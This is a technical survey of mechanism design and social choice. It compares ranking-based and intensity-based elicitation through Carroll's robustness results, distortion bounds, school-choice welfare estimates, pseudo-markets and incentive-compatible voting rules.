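With three outcomes, a designer can learn Ann's favourite by giving her whatever she names, but can't learn only whether her favourite is x. Suppose "yes" leads to lottery p and "no" to lottery q. Ann should answer yes if she ranks the outcomes x, y, z, and no if she ranks them y, x, z. Swapping two neighbouring outcomes in a ranking can't change the chance of the third, so z must have the same chance in both lotteries. Comparing x, z, y with z, x, y shows that y must too. The lotteries are therefore identical, and Ann has no reason to answer truthfully.

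Asking for her second choice fails for a different reason. Suppose Ann values x, y and z at 10, 9 and 0, or at 0, 8 and 9. Her second choice is y in both cases, so if she is to answer truthfully, naming y must give her a better lottery than naming x. Because expected utility is linear, naming y must also be better for her if her values are the average of the two lists, which is 5, 8.5 and 4.5. But her second choice is then x, so she would gain by misreporting it.

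Azrieli and colleagues find that, when people may have any beliefs about the chances in a random draw, a designer can learn something about their preferences if and only if it can be learned by offering a list of menus and asking for a favourite from each. The designer then draws one of the menus and gives the person her choice from it. A student's ordered list of her top 12 schools meets this condition. If we remove any 11 schools, her favourite among the rest is always in her top 12, and her choices from all such menus reveal the top 12 in order.

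The designer can learn more if people trust the stated probabilities. To find out which of three outcomes, x, y and z, Ann likes least, the designer can ask her to name it and then toss a coin between the other two. If x is her least favourite and she names y instead, she gets an even chance of x in place of an even chance of y. But this works only if she believes the chances are exactly equal. If she thinks that naming x makes z slightly more likely than naming y does, and she loves z, she may name x even when y is her least favourite.

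Azrieli and colleagues show that, for questions that treat all outcomes alike, stated probabilities let a designer learn any division of the ranking into consecutive tiers, such as the top 3, the next 5 and the rest. With m outcomes, there are 2^(m−1) such divisions. Without trusted probabilities, the designer can learn only the m divisions that list some number of top choices in order and group the rest together.

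These results concern only whether some mechanism can reveal the information. They don't show that a school match that lets students rank at most 12 schools is strategy-proof. A student who expects to be turned down by all her favourites may gain by replacing one of them on her list with a safer school.

Carroll's main theorem also applies to designers who need only part of a ranking. For example, suppose the goal depends only on people's top choices, and the designer must allow for every interdependent pattern of the remaining details. Then, if the goal is achievable, the designer can achieve it by asking only for top choices. This version replaces the assumption of strict rankings with a similar one, that small changes in utilities never change the relevant information.

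### How much robustness to ask for

Carroll's case for interdependence starts from the usual reason for collecting only rankings, which is that people find it hard to work out their own preferences over lotteries. If so, we can describe them as uncertain about their utilities, and other people may know something relevant. Interdependence is also realistic in many applications. For example, a voter may have firm views on the main issues but know little about a candidate's other qualities, and learning what other voters know could change how strongly she prefers that candidate.

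This argument assumes that others' information can change how much a voter prefers one candidate to another but never which one she prefers. Carroll's theorem can allow rankings to depend on others' information too, but then mechanisms that collect only rankings also face harder constraints. Feng, Niemeyer and Wu (2023), in *The limits of ex post implementation without transfers*, show that a mechanism without payments or lotteries generally can't satisfy ex post incentive constraints unless people's preferences are almost independent of others' information or almost the same. Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues (2006), in *The Limits of ex post Implementation*, found that with payments, generally only constant rules satisfy these constraints when people have several pieces of private information. So requiring full robustness to interdependence supports asking only for rankings mainly because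 the model assumes that others' information can't change them.

Success under every pattern is also a strong requirement. The staircase is a carefully built worst case, and Carroll's theorem doesn't measure how often a mechanism would fail in practice or how badly. If other people's information has only a small effect on Carol's intensities, Ann can change Carol's choice between the two coin tosses only when Carol is almost indifferent. A designer might accept this risk to achieve a goal that rankings alone can't.

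Interdependence also doesn't justify every mechanism that collects rankings. Carroll gives an example with two outcomes in which Ann and Bob each prefer a or b with equal probability. The mechanism picks a if their rankings agree and b if they don't. Whatever Ann reports, she expects an even chance of a or b, so the mechanism is ordinally Bayesian incentive compatible. But suppose Ann prefers a, and getting it is worth 1 to her if Bob also prefers a but 2 if he prefers b. If she tells the truth, she gets a only when Bob prefers it too, which is worth 0.5 on average, whereas if she lies, she gets a only when Bob prefers b, which is worth 1 on average. The usual reason for collecting rankings therefore counts against this mechanism, and Carroll finds no sensible way to extend the theorem to Bayesian incentive compatibility.

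When a designer can settle for less robustness, a single question about lotteries may be useful. In another of Carroll's examples, the designer knows that four people all rank four goods in the order a, b, c, d. Asking for rankings would therefore add no information, and the obvious fair choice is to assign the goods at random. But the designer could also propose that the first two people toss a coin for a and d while the last two toss a coin for b and c, and adopt this plan only if all four agree.

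Suppose everyone values a at 1 and d at 0. The first two people value b at 0.3 and c at 0.1, and the last two value b at 0.9 and c at 0.7. The proposal raises the average utility of the first two from 0.35 to 0.5 and that of the last two from 0.65 to 0.8. Nobody can gain by giving a false answer, because each person's answer matters only when the other three agree.

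## How much welfare is lost when intensities are ignored?

Carroll's theorems concern designers whose goals depend only on rankings. A designer who wants to maximize total utility can't always identify the best outcome from rankings alone. In 2006 Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein proposed measuring the resulting loss by its worst case, which they called *distortion*.

### A vote between two options

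Suppose half the voters value option a at 0.51 and option b at 0.49, and the other half value a at 0 and b at 1. The options tie, so a rule that uses only rankings may pick a. Voters then get 0.255 on average, whereas b would have given them 0.745, about 2.9 times as much. As the first half get closer to indifference, the ratio approaches 3. A rule that picks b in a tie can do just as badly, because the intensities could be reversed. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) introduces the subject with a similar example.

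The distortion of a rule f is the highest value that this ratio reaches or approaches, over all the utilities that voters might have:

$$\text{distortion}(f)=\sup\;\frac{\max_x W(x)}{W(f)},$$

where W(x) is the total utility of option x and W(f) is the total utility of the option that f picks from the rankings. If f uses a lottery, W(f) is an average. Tossing a coin in the example gives voters 0.5 on average, which reduces the ratio to about 1.5.

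### What the ratio assumes about people

A person's choices between lotteries don't determine the zero or the unit of their utility. Distortion depends on both, and they must be comparable across people. Without any restriction, one voter's utilities could be in the millions and everyone else's close to zero, and no one could tell from the rankings who that voter was. *Metric Distortion of Social Choice Rules* (2016) notes that distortion is then unbounded for rules without lotteries. For rules with lotteries, it is at least proportional to the number of options, m. Drawing an option at random achieves a factor of m, because it picks the best option with probability 1/m.

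Most of the literature therefore assumes *unit-sum* utilities, which are never negative and add up to 1 for each voter. Another common convention gives each voter's best option a utility of 1 and worst option a utility of 0. Under this second convention, if there are only two options, all voters care equally about the outcome, so a tie in the rankings is also a tie in total utility, and majority rule has a distortion of 1.

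The designer can't tell which convention is right from the voters' choices between a and b. Given lotteries between a and b, someone with utilities of 0.51 and 0.49 and someone with utilities of 1 and 0 both choose the one with the higher chance of a. The designer can tell them apart only by adding a third outcome worth 0 to both, such as getting nothing. The first person would then choose b for certain over a 95% chance of a and a 5% chance of nothing, while the second would take the gamble. Even then, the designer has to assume that getting nothing is equally bad for both.

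The ratio also depends on where zero utility is set. Adding 1 to every utility in the example changes nobody's choices and leaves b ahead by the same amount, but the ratio falls from 2.9 to 1.4.

### Bounds for normalised utilities

With unit-sum utilities and m options, picking the option with the most first places has a distortion of at most m². Suppose there are ten options. The winner is the favourite of at least a tenth of the voters, and each of those voters values it at 0.1 or more, so its average utility is at least 0.01. No option can average more than 1, so the distortion is at most 100.

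No rule without lotteries does better than order m². Suppose eight of the ten options are each the favourite of one eighth of the voters. Four of these groups rank x second, and the other four rank y second.

- If the rule picks x or y, everyone may value her favourite at 1 and the rest at 0, so the winner is worth nothing to anybody.
- If the rule picks one group's favourite, that group may value all ten options at 0.1, while nobody else values the winner at all. The winner then averages 0.0125. If this group ranks x second, the voters who rank y second may value their top two options at 0.5 each, which gives y an average of about 0.26, or 21 times as much.

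Some familiar rules are worse still, such as the Borda rule, whose distortion is unbounded. It gives an option points for its place in each voter's ranking, such as 3, 2, 1 and 0 when there are four options. If half the voters rank the options a, b, d, c and the other half rank them c, b, d, a, then b wins with an average of 2 points per voter, against 1.5 for a and c. But if each voter values only their first choice, b is worth nothing to anyone.

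Lotteries reduce the loss to the order of √m, which *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) reports is the best possible. To see why some loss remains, suppose there are 100 options and ten equal groups of voters, each with its own favourite. Any lottery gives at least one of these favourites a chance of 10% or less. The group that likes it may value it at 1 and everything else at 0, while all other voters value every option at 0.01. That favourite then has an average value of 0.109 and every other option 0.009, so the lottery averages at most 0.019, and welfare is lower by a factor of at least about 5.7.

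*Computational Aspects of Distortion* (2026) gives exact values for small numbers of options. The rules in the table pick each option with probability proportional to its score. The harmonic rule gives an option 1 point for a first place, 1/2 for a second, 1/3 for a third and so on.

| Lottery in proportion to | 2 options | 3 options | 4 options | 5 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First places | 1.522 | 2.155 | 3.000 | 4.000 |
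| Borda points | 1.522 | 2.000 | 2.556 | 3.148 |
| Harmonic points | 1.556 | 1.987 | 2.354 | 2.682 |

All three rules are also strategy-proof. Each is equivalent to drawing a voter at random and then drawing an option from her ranking, with higher-ranked options at least as likely as lower-ranked ones. A false ranking can therefore only move probability towards options she likes less. The rule that chooses each option with probability proportional to its number of first places is random dictatorship.

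#### Assigning goods

The example with 100 options carries over to assignment. Suppose each of 100 people is to receive one of 100 goods. The people form ten groups of ten. Everyone in a group has the same ranking, and each group has its own favourite good. One member of each group values that good at 1 and every other good at 0, while the other nine members value every good at 0.01.

Giving each favourite to the person who cares about it produces a total of 10.9. A rule that uses only rankings can't identify that person. If she is the member of her group with the lowest chance of getting the favourite, her chance is at most 10%, so the average total is at most 1.9. The loss is again a factor of about 5.7, and it grows with the square root of the number of people. Filos-Ratsikas, Frederiksen and Zhang proved in 2014 that the loss under random priority grows at the same rate, so no other rule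 based on rankings improves on random priority by more than a constant factor.

### Voters and candidates in a space

Guarantees are much better if we assume that voters and candidates are points in a space, such as a map of political positions. The distance between a voter and a candidate measures how much the voter dislikes that candidate, but the voting rule uses only each voter's ranking of the candidates from nearest to farthest. The rule's *metric distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the winner's total distance from the voters to the smallest such total for any candidate.

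With two candidates and a tied vote, the ratio can still be 3. Suppose candidates a and b are at distance 2 from each other, the half of the voters who prefer a are at the midpoint, and the half who prefer b are at b. The average distance from the voters to the winner is then 1.5 if a wins and 0.5 if b wins. A coin toss gives an expected average distance of 1, so even a lottery can do worse than the best candidate by a factor of 2.

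For rules without lotteries, 3 is also the worst that need happen, however many candidates there are. Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah proved this in 2020. They showed that there is always a candidate w for whom one can pair each voter v with a voter u, using everyone exactly once on each side, so that v likes w at least as much as u's favourite, $t_u$. If o is the candidate with the lowest total cost, then

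$$d(v,w)\le d(v,t_u)\le d(v,o)+d(o,u)+d(u,t_u)\le d(v,o)+2\,d(u,o).$$

The first step uses v's ranking. The second uses the *triangle inequality* (a detour is never shorter than the direct route). The third holds because u's favourite is at least as close to u as o is. Summing over all pairs shows that w's total distance from the voters is at most three times o's.

Kizilkaya and Kempe later found a simple rule, Plurality Veto, that produces such a candidate. Each candidate starts with one point for every first place. The voters then take turns removing a point from their least favourite among the candidates who still have any, and the last candidate with points wins. Suppose two voters rank the candidates a, c, b, two rank them b, c, a, and one ranks them c, b, a. The two supporters of a remove both of b's points, the two supporters of b remove both of a's, and c wins. The pairing matches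 each voter with the voter whose first place gave the point she removed. The winner still had points when she made her choice, so she likes the winner at least as much as the candidate she took the point from.

Random dictatorship, which elects the favourite of a randomly chosen voter u, has a factor slightly below 3. The inequality above holds on average over the choice of u. When u is v herself, her cost is at most d(v, o) rather than three times that, so with n voters the factor is 3 − 2/n. An ordinary dictatorship can lose a factor of 2n − 1, since the dictator may be halfway between two candidates while everyone else is located at the one she rejects.

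The metric assumption helps because a voter who is indifferent between two candidates who are far apart must be far from both. She is then poorly served whichever of them wins, which limits how good the best candidate can be. With unit-sum utilities, nothing similar prevents a rule from picking an option that is almost worthless to everyone. The metric assumption also includes a comparison between people, because it measures all voters' distances on a common scale.

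Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*, defend the approach because the voting rule has no information about the space. They argue that a rule that does well in every space consistent with the rankings is unlikely to give unreasonable results, whether or not any particular space describes the voters. This is a fair reason to prefer one voting rule to another, but it doesn't make the distortion bound of 3 an estimate of the loss in a real election.

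#### Lotteries below 3

For some years, economists and computer scientists conjectured that the best lottery would achieve the factor of 2 from the coin toss. Two groups disproved this in 2021 and 2022, and no rule can guarantee a factor below about 2.1126. In *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier* (2023), Charikar and colleagues found the first rule with a factor clearly below 3, at 2.753. The rule mixes two lotteries, chosen so that one does best in the spaces where the other does worst.

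One of the two is the *maximal lottery*. It is a player's equilibrium strategy in a game where two players each name a candidate and a randomly drawn voter decides which player wins. Used alone, it has a distortion of 3.

In 2026 the best factor fell to 2.5, and then to 2.1441 in *Draw, Then Draw* (2026). Cai and colleagues then lowered it to 2.1248 with a single lottery from a game of this kind. In the simplest version of their game, one player draws several candidates from her lottery, the other player names one, and the random voter picks her favourite among them all. They credit the main ideas of their analysis to the AI models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The remaining gap between 2.1126 and 2.1248 is small.

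*Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (2026) collects results on lotteries that use less than the full rankings:

| What the lottery can depend on | Best factor |
|---|---|
| Full rankings | Between 2.1126 and 2.1248 |
| How many voters have each ranking of any three candidates | 7/3 |
| How many voters prefer each candidate in each pair | 3 |
| Only which candidate in each pair has a majority | 4 |

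A lottery over many candidates may be hard to explain to voters. Seddighin and Seddighin (2026), in *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates*, prove that a lottery over two candidates is always enough to get a distortion below 3. The guaranteed improvement is far too small to matter in practice, but it grows if many voters share a favourite. If half of them do, a two-candidate lottery achieves 7/3. No method that randomizes over only two candidates can guarantee a lower distortion in all elections.

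*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) uses distortion to examine whether AI systems trained on people's comparisons between answers serve people's preferences.

### A few numerical questions

A designer can also ask for only some intensities. In *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain*, Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2020) study rules without lotteries that use every voter's ranking and each voter's answers to a few numerical questions.

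One rule asks each voter how much she values her favourite option and picks the option with the highest total of these answers. No option's total utility can exceed the sum of all the answers. This sum is divided among at most m options, so the winner gets at least 1/m of it. With one question per voter, the best option therefore has at most m times the winner's total utility. Each voter's utilities don't have to add up to 1, but voters have to answer on a common scale. Amanatidis and colleagues show that asking for the values of each voter's top λ options reduces the factor from m to 1 + (m − 1)/λ.

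They also use a method that searches each ranking. With 100 options, it works as follows:

- Ask the voter how much she values her favourite.
- Find the last option in her ranking that is worth at least a tenth as much. Asking about the middle of the remaining range each time takes at most seven questions.
- Count every option from her second choice down to that point as worth exactly a tenth of her favourite, and everything below it as worth nothing.
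- Pick the option with the highest total.

Options above the cutoff may be worth up to ten times the value the rule assigns them, which contributes at most 10 to the factor by which welfare is reduced. Each option below the cutoff is worth less than a tenth of the voter's favourite. Since the favourites together are worth at most 100 times as much as the winner, ignoring the options below the cutoff adds at most another 10. The total factor is at most 20, or 2√m in general.

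For 100 options, the search is no better than spending the same eight questions on the top eight options, which guarantees a factor of about 13. With 1,000 options and eleven questions, the search does better, guaranteeing a factor of 63 compared with 92 for asking about the top eleven. Using more cutoffs lowers the factor further. If m is the number of options, a number of questions proportional to (log m)² brings the factor down to a constant that doesn't depend on m.

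The questions can be simpler than "what is this worth to you?" With unit-sum utilities, the same constant guarantee is possible using only questions such as "is a at least half as good as b?", which amounts to asking whether an agent likes a for certain at least as much as an even chance of b or an outcome worth 0. If the answers are wrong by at most a constant factor, such as 2, the guarantees get worse only by a constant factor.

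All these guarantees assume honest answers, since a strategy-proof rule without lotteries can't use the numbers when voters have no ties.

### Pycia's cost of ordinality and a measure based on ranks

Marek Pycia's 2014 paper *The Cost of Ordinality* belongs to a line of work on what assignment systems could gain by asking about intensities. Pycia and Ünver (2025) show that, without payments, a mechanism must give up *group strategy-proofness*, the guarantee that no group can gain by misreporting together, to use anything beyond rankings. For example, the mechanism in which Ann's scores determine whether Bob or Carol picks after her is not group strategy-proof, because Ann and Bob can misreport together to help Bob without hurting Ann.

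A designer who accepts this restriction may prefer a measure of welfare that doesn't need utilities. Chakrabarty and Swamy propose one, *rank approximation*, in *Welfare Maximization and Truthfulness in Mechanism Design with Ordinal Preferences*. For every k, it divides the number of people who get one of their top k choices by the highest number possible, and an assignment's score is the lowest of these ratios. Suppose that at most six of ten people could get their first choice and at most nine could get one of their top two. If an assignment gives three people their first choice, eight people (including those three) one of their top two, and everyone one of their top three, the ratios are 1/2, 8/9 and 1 from then on, so the assignment scores 1/2.

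If everyone gets the same utility from their first choice, the same from their second choice, and so on, this assignment also achieves at least half of the highest possible total utility. As with stochastic dominance, the total is a sum of terms, one for each k, and the assignment achieves at least half of the maximum possible value of each term. But when intensities differ between people, the measure doesn't reflect the resulting loss. If three people all rank three goods the same way, every assignment that uses all the goods gets a perfect score, regardless of who cares most about getting the best one.

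### Estimating intensities from school applications

Worst cases don't show how much a real city loses by ignoring intensities. Economists have tried to estimate this from school applications, although the families usually submit only ranked lists. Abdulkadiroğlu, Agarwal and Pathak (2017), in *The Welfare Effects of Coordinated Assignment*, use the lists of 69,907 New York students who chose among 497 high school programmes. They assume that student i's utility from programme j is

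$$u_{ij}=v_{ij}-d_{ij},$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance from her home in miles. The value $v_{ij}$ depends on the school's characteristics, the student's characteristics and her personal tastes. The formula has the same form as value minus payment, with miles in place of money.

Researchers can use distance to recover intensities. Suppose 60% of students who live one mile further from school A than from school B rank A above B, but only 40% of those who live three miles further from A do. If the two groups have the same tastes, then A is worth between one and three extra miles to 20% of students. Comparing many such distances gives the whole distribution of v.

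This requires students' unobserved tastes to be unrelated to where they live, given their observed characteristics. If families who love A move close to it, some of the difference between 60% and 40% comes from who lives there. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues also assume normally distributed tastes to make estimation manageable.

#### Welfare in miles

Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues compare several school assignments with the one that maximises total utility, measured in miles, subject only to the number of places. Sending students to the nearest school with room falls short of this maximum by 18.96 miles per student. New York's system, which uses students' reported rankings and schools' priorities, falls short by 3.73 miles, so it achieves about 80% of the possible gain over the nearest-school assignment. An assignment in which no student could be made better off without making another worse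 off falls short by 3.11 miles.

The 3.11 miles don't measure only the welfare lost by ignoring intensities, because the maximum also disregards the priorities of more than 200 selective programmes. The scale also involves some extrapolation. The gap of 18.96 miles is more than four times the average distance to a student's first choice (4.43 miles), so it relies on the last mile of a very long journey being as unpleasant as the first.

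Using miles is harmless for a single student, because any unit would describe her choices equally well, but adding up miles across students can be misleading. Suppose one family drives to school at two minutes per mile and would travel eight extra miles for a place at A. Another takes the bus at eight minutes per mile and would travel five. The place should go to the family with the car if we compare miles, but to the family on the bus if we compare minutes, because the bus trip would take 40 extra minutes each way and the drive would take 16.

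Economists often justify adding up money values by saying that the winners could compensate the losers. Agarwal and Somaini (2019) point out in *Revealed Preference Analysis of School Choice Models* that this justification doesn't work when utility is measured in miles, because people can't transfer miles to each other. They note that one can still count how many students prefer each assignment without comparing utilities between people.

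*School Choice with Independent versus Consolidated Districts* (2020) reports both ordinal and cardinal results for Budapest. Merging the city's school districts puts 73% of matched students in a school they prefer and fewer than 3% in one they like less. These figures depend only on how each student ranks the schools. The study also finds that the average gain is worth living five kilometres closer to school, a result that requires a utility formula and a comparison between families.

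#### When the lists aren't truthful

Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues assume that students rank schools truthfully, since New York's method is strategy-proof apart from its limit of 12 choices. In *Beyond Truth-Telling*, Fack, Grenet and He (2015) reject this assumption for data from Paris, where students may leave out schools they don't expect to get into. The Paris data are consistent with a weaker assumption, that each student ends up at her favourite among the schools that would admit her.

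Schools in Cambridge, Massachusetts, used an *immediate acceptance* method, in which places at each school go first to students who ranked it first, so listing a popular school first is a gamble. Suppose a family that lists A first has a 40% chance of getting A and otherwise gets C, while listing B first guarantees B. If C is worth 0 to the family, listing A first shows that B is worth at most 40% as much as A. The list therefore contains information about intensity, provided the analyst knows what chances the family thought it had.

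*Demand Analysis Using Strategic Reports* (Agarwal and Somaini, 2018) uses this idea to estimate preferences in Cambridge. Students there had priority at their two closest schools, and the rankings change abruptly where that priority ends, which suggests many families were responding to the rules. Although 83% of students got the school they listed first, the estimates imply only 72% got their true first choice.

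The welfare comparison depends on how families behave. If they choose their lists optimally, the average student prefers the Cambridge method to *deferred acceptance*, the basis of New York's system, by the equivalent of 0.08 miles, or about 130 metres. The advantage shrinks if families misjudge their chances, and if they all list schools truthfully, deferred acceptance is better. *Structural Estimation of a Model of School Choices*, by Calsamiglia, Fu and Güell, also estimates a loss from deferred acceptance in Barcelona, where switching to it from immediate acceptance would lower average welfare by 1,020 euros. Switching instead to top trading cycles, in which students trade their priorities, would raise average welfare by 460 euros.

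#### A direct estimate from Seattle

Comparing one ranking method with another doesn't show what a city could gain by collecting utilities. Further changes to ranking methods may achieve little in large markets, where all ordinal mechanisms that are symmetric and, in the limit, ordinally efficient and strategy-proof lead to the same allocation. Liu and Pycia proved this in 2016, as Eraslan, Fox and colleagues note in *Cardinal-Preference Mechanism Welfare Gains*.

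Eraslan, Fox and He (2026), in *Measuring the Welfare Gains from Cardinal-Preference Mechanisms in School Choice*, estimate the gain from using intensities for 898 students and 11 schools in Seattle. They compare the probabilistic serial rule with mechanisms that maximise average utility under different restrictions:

| Restriction on the cardinal mechanism | Average gain over the serial rule |
|---|---|
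| Only the number of places | 0.053 |
| No student prefers another's lottery | About 0.042 |
| Students buy chances at common prices with equal budgets | 0.002 |

A gain of 0.053 is equivalent to moving 5.3 percentage points of probability from the average student's worst school to her best. The last row gives the best market equilibrium they found, so asking for intensities gains almost nothing there. The scale again assumes that the difference between the best and worst schools counts equally for every student.

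## Can a mechanism get people to report intensities, and can people do it?

The market for chances in the Seattle study goes back to 1979, when Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a way of assigning people to positions such as jobs or rooms. Everyone gets the same amount of artificial money to spend on chances at the positions, and the money has no use outside the mechanism. Someone who spends more on one position has less left for the others, so she can't improve her chances at all of them by exaggerating how much she wants them.

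### Buying chances with equal budgets

In Hylland and Zeckhauser's *pseudo-market*, people buy probabilities rather than goods:

1. Each person reports a utility for every good.
2. The organiser gives everyone a budget of 1 and sets a price for each good. The price is the cost of getting the good for certain, so a half chance costs half as much.
3. For each person, a computer finds the affordable lottery with the highest expected utility according to her report. The probabilities in each lottery must add up to 1.
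4. The organiser adjusts the prices until the chances that people buy of each good add up to the number of copies. A draw then produces a definite assignment with those chances.

Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol all rank three goods in the order a, b, c, and all value a at 1 and c at 0. They disagree only about b. The right prices are then 1.875 for a, 1.125 for b and 0 for c:

| | Value of b | Chance of a | Chance of b | Chance of c | Expected utility |
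|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.9 | 0 | 0.889 | 0.111 | 0.800 |
| Bob | 0.6 | 0.467 | 0.111 | 0.422 | 0.533 |
| Carol | 0.1 | 0.533 | 0 | 0.467 | 0.533 |

Ann spends her whole budget on b and Carol spends hers on a. For Bob, the two goods are equally good value for money, so he is happy with what the others leave. A mechanism that collects only rankings and treats people with the same ranking alike would give everyone a one-third chance of each good. Compared with that, Ann and Carol gain and Bob is just as well off. Nobody envies anyone else's lottery, because they all have the same budget and could have bought it.

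But Bob can do better by lying. If he claims that b is worth 0.75 to him, the price of b rises to 1.286 and the price of a falls to 1.714. Ann can then buy only a 77.8% chance of b. Bob gets a 22.2% chance of b and a 41.7% chance of a, which is worth 0.55 to him, compared with 0.533 if he reports honestly. He gains because his report changes the prices. In a market with thousands of people, one report would hardly affect prices. *A Truthful Cardinal Mechanism for One-Sided Matching* (Abebe, Cole and colleagues, 2019) notes that the incentives to misreport are strong, especially when there are few participants.

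Setting prices differently wouldn't solve this, because Zhou's 1990 theorem shows that no mechanism for three or more people can be strategy-proof, efficient and symmetric at once. A mechanism can have any two of these properties. The pseudo-market is symmetric and efficient, random priority is symmetric and strategy-proof, and letting people pick in a fixed order is strategy-proof and efficient.

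### Paying with lost chances

Abebe and colleagues give up exact efficiency to get honest reports of utilities. They start from the *partial allocation* mechanism, which Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel published in 2013. The organiser first finds the lotteries that maximise the product of everyone's expected utilities. She then multiplies all of Ann's chances by

$$f=\frac{\text{product of the others' utilities in this assignment}}{\text{product of the others' utilities if Ann were absent}}.$$

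If Ann's utility before this reduction is u, she ends up with fu, the product of everyone's utilities divided by a number that her report doesn't affect. So Ann wants the organiser to maximise the true product, and an honest report makes the organiser do that. The lost chances work like the payments in the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism. Ann always keeps at least 1/e, or about 37%, of her utility.

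The drawback is that Ann sometimes gets nothing, which is unacceptable if the goods are homes. Abebe and colleagues solve this by dealing with people in random batches:

- The organiser draws half of the people at random and runs the partial allocation mechanism for them, measuring each person's utility as her gain over a randomly chosen good.
- Each person in the batch receives half of the resulting chances. A random good makes up the rest of her probability.
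- The organiser repeats this with the remaining people and whatever is left of the goods.

Since only half of the people share all the goods in the first round, enough is left over for the random part. Ann's report matters only if the organiser draws her. She then gets the value of a random good plus half of her gain from the partial allocation mechanism, so reporting honestly is still best for her.

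#### A benchmark without a common unit

Abebe and colleagues judge the mechanism by comparing each person's utility with what she would get in the *Nash bargaining solution*, the assignment that maximises the product of people's gains over getting a random good. Multiplying one person's utilities by 10, or adding 10 to all of them, doesn't change this assignment, so the organiser doesn't have to decide whose unit of utility counts for more. But some differences in intensity also have no effect. If everyone prefers the same good and finds all the others equally good, the solution gives everyone an equal chance of it, even if some people say they want it a thousand times more than others do.

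Abebe and colleagues prove that any mechanism based on rankings can leave someone with only about 1/(n − 1) of her benchmark utility, where n is the number of people. Take 101 people and 101 goods:

- The first 100 people value good 1 at 1. Each has a different second choice and values everything else at 0.
- For one of these people, the second choice is worth almost nothing. For the other 99 it is worth almost 1.
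- The last person values good 1 at 0 and every other good at 1.

Rankings don't show which of the first 100 people cares most about good 1. At least one of them gets it with a probability of 1% or less, and if she is the one who cares most, her utility is only about 0.01. The Nash bargaining solution gives her good 1, the other 99 their second choices, and gives her second choice to the last person. Everyone's utility is then close to 1, so the ratio approaches 100.

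For the new mechanism, the ratio is at most 4eρ. The factor ρ is needed because a person can be worse off in an assignment of this kind when a rival leaves. Suppose Ann values goods 1, 2 and 3 at 1, 2 and 0, Bob values them at 0, 2 and 1, and Carol wants only good 3. The highest product of utilities comes from giving good 1 to Ann, good 2 to Bob and good 3 to Carol. If Carol leaves, Bob can receive good 3, and the highest product comes from splitting good 2 equally between Ann and Bob. Bob's utility then falls from 2 to 1.5.

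Abebe and colleagues show that ρ grows more slowly than any power of n, and they found no such losses in a large set of test cases. With ρ equal to 1, the guaranteed ratio is about 10.9, which is better than the limit for rankings only when there are at least 12 people. Like distortion, the ratio depends on where each person's zero is, although the Nash bargaining solution itself doesn't.

### Voting without payments

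In a vote, everyone gets the same outcome, so the organiser can't reduce Ann's chances without changing the outcome for everyone else. With only two options, voters also have nothing to trade. Everyone who prefers a wants the highest possible chance of a, however much they care, so they would all choose the same report. Yaron Azrieli and Semin Kim showed in 2014 that, when voters' preferences are independent, no Bayesian incentive compatible rule improves on the best rules based on rankings, which are weighted majority rules.

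With three options, a voter can accept a lower chance of her first choice in return for a higher chance of her second. *Ordinal versus Cardinal Voting Rules* (Kim 2013), an early version of the 2017 article, examines this case. It assumes that the options look alike in advance, meaning that each ranking is equally likely and the strength of people's preferences doesn't depend on which option they rank first.

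#### Efficient rules based on rankings

Kim first considers rules that collect only rankings, and calls one efficient if no other such rule gives every voter a higher expected utility. Every efficient rule adds up points from each voter's ranking. The points for each place are the average utility the voter gets from an option in that place, multiplied by a weight for that voter. With three options, this is the Borda rule with 1, 1/2 and 0 points if all voters have the same weight, value their best option at 1 and their worst at 0, and are equally likely to value their second choice at anything in between.

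Under these rules, truth-telling is best on average. Before Ann votes, each option is equally likely to lead on the other voters' points. Her own points make her reported first choice the most likely winner, her second choice the next most likely, and so on. A false ranking would assign the same chances in the wrong order. Kim's theorem also covers rules that break ties in favour of a particular option. For any such rule, some other rule gives every voter the same expected utility and makes truth-telling best.

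This fails when some options are more popular than others. Suppose Ann ranks a above b above c, and the only other voter, Bob, almost certainly ranks a last. If his ranking is c, b, a, an honest vote by Ann leads to a three-way tie under the Borda rule, which gives c a one-third chance of winning. Ann can make sure that b wins by ranking it first, so she will lie if b is almost as good as a for her.

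#### A better rule with one extra question

Kim then asks each voter whether her second choice is worth more or less than $1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.71. Second choices get 0.85 points from voters who answer "more" and 0.35 from those who answer "less", which are the average values in the two groups. With two voters and three options, Ann's chances are:

| Ann's answer | First choice wins | Second choice wins | Third choice wins |
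|---|---|---|---|
| More | 52% | 48% | 0% |
| Less | 67% | 27% | 6% |

If her second choice is worth 0.9, answering "more" gives her 0.95 on average and "less" gives her 0.91. If it is worth 0.5, "more" gives her 0.76 and "less" gives her 0.80. She is indifferent between the two answers at the cutoff of 0.71, so everyone answers truthfully.

The two voters' total utility averages 1.625, compared with 1.583 under the Borda rule. An organiser who knew their exact utilities could achieve 1.639, so asking this single question achieves three quarters of the possible improvement over the Borda rule. Kim proves that an incentive compatible rule of this kind beats every rule based on rankings whenever there are at least five voters whose preferences come from the same distribution.

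An organiser can't get the rest by asking for exact numbers. If she picked the option with the highest total reported utility, and Bob reported honestly, Ann would do best to report 1 for her second choice if its true value is above 0.75 and 0 if it is below. The numbers would then contain less information than the answers to Kim's question.

*A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility* (Kikuchi and Koriyama, 2023) shows that this problem arises with any number of people and options, when utilities can take any value between 0 and 1 and may be correlated between people. If every combination of utilities is possible and no single combination has positive probability, only dictatorships are both efficient and Bayesian incentive compatible. A rule is efficient here if no other rule, including those that use intensities, makes someone better off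 on average without making anyone worse off.

Kikuchi and Koriyama first show that an efficient rule must maximise a weighted sum of utilities. Unless one person has all the weight, at least one person has some weight but no more than half the total. That person gains by exaggerating, reporting 1 for her best option and 0 for her worst. This can only help her, and it has some chance of changing the result because the others' reports might leave the options almost tied. Kim's rule doesn't contradict the theorem because, although it beats all rules based on rankings, it isn't fully efficient.

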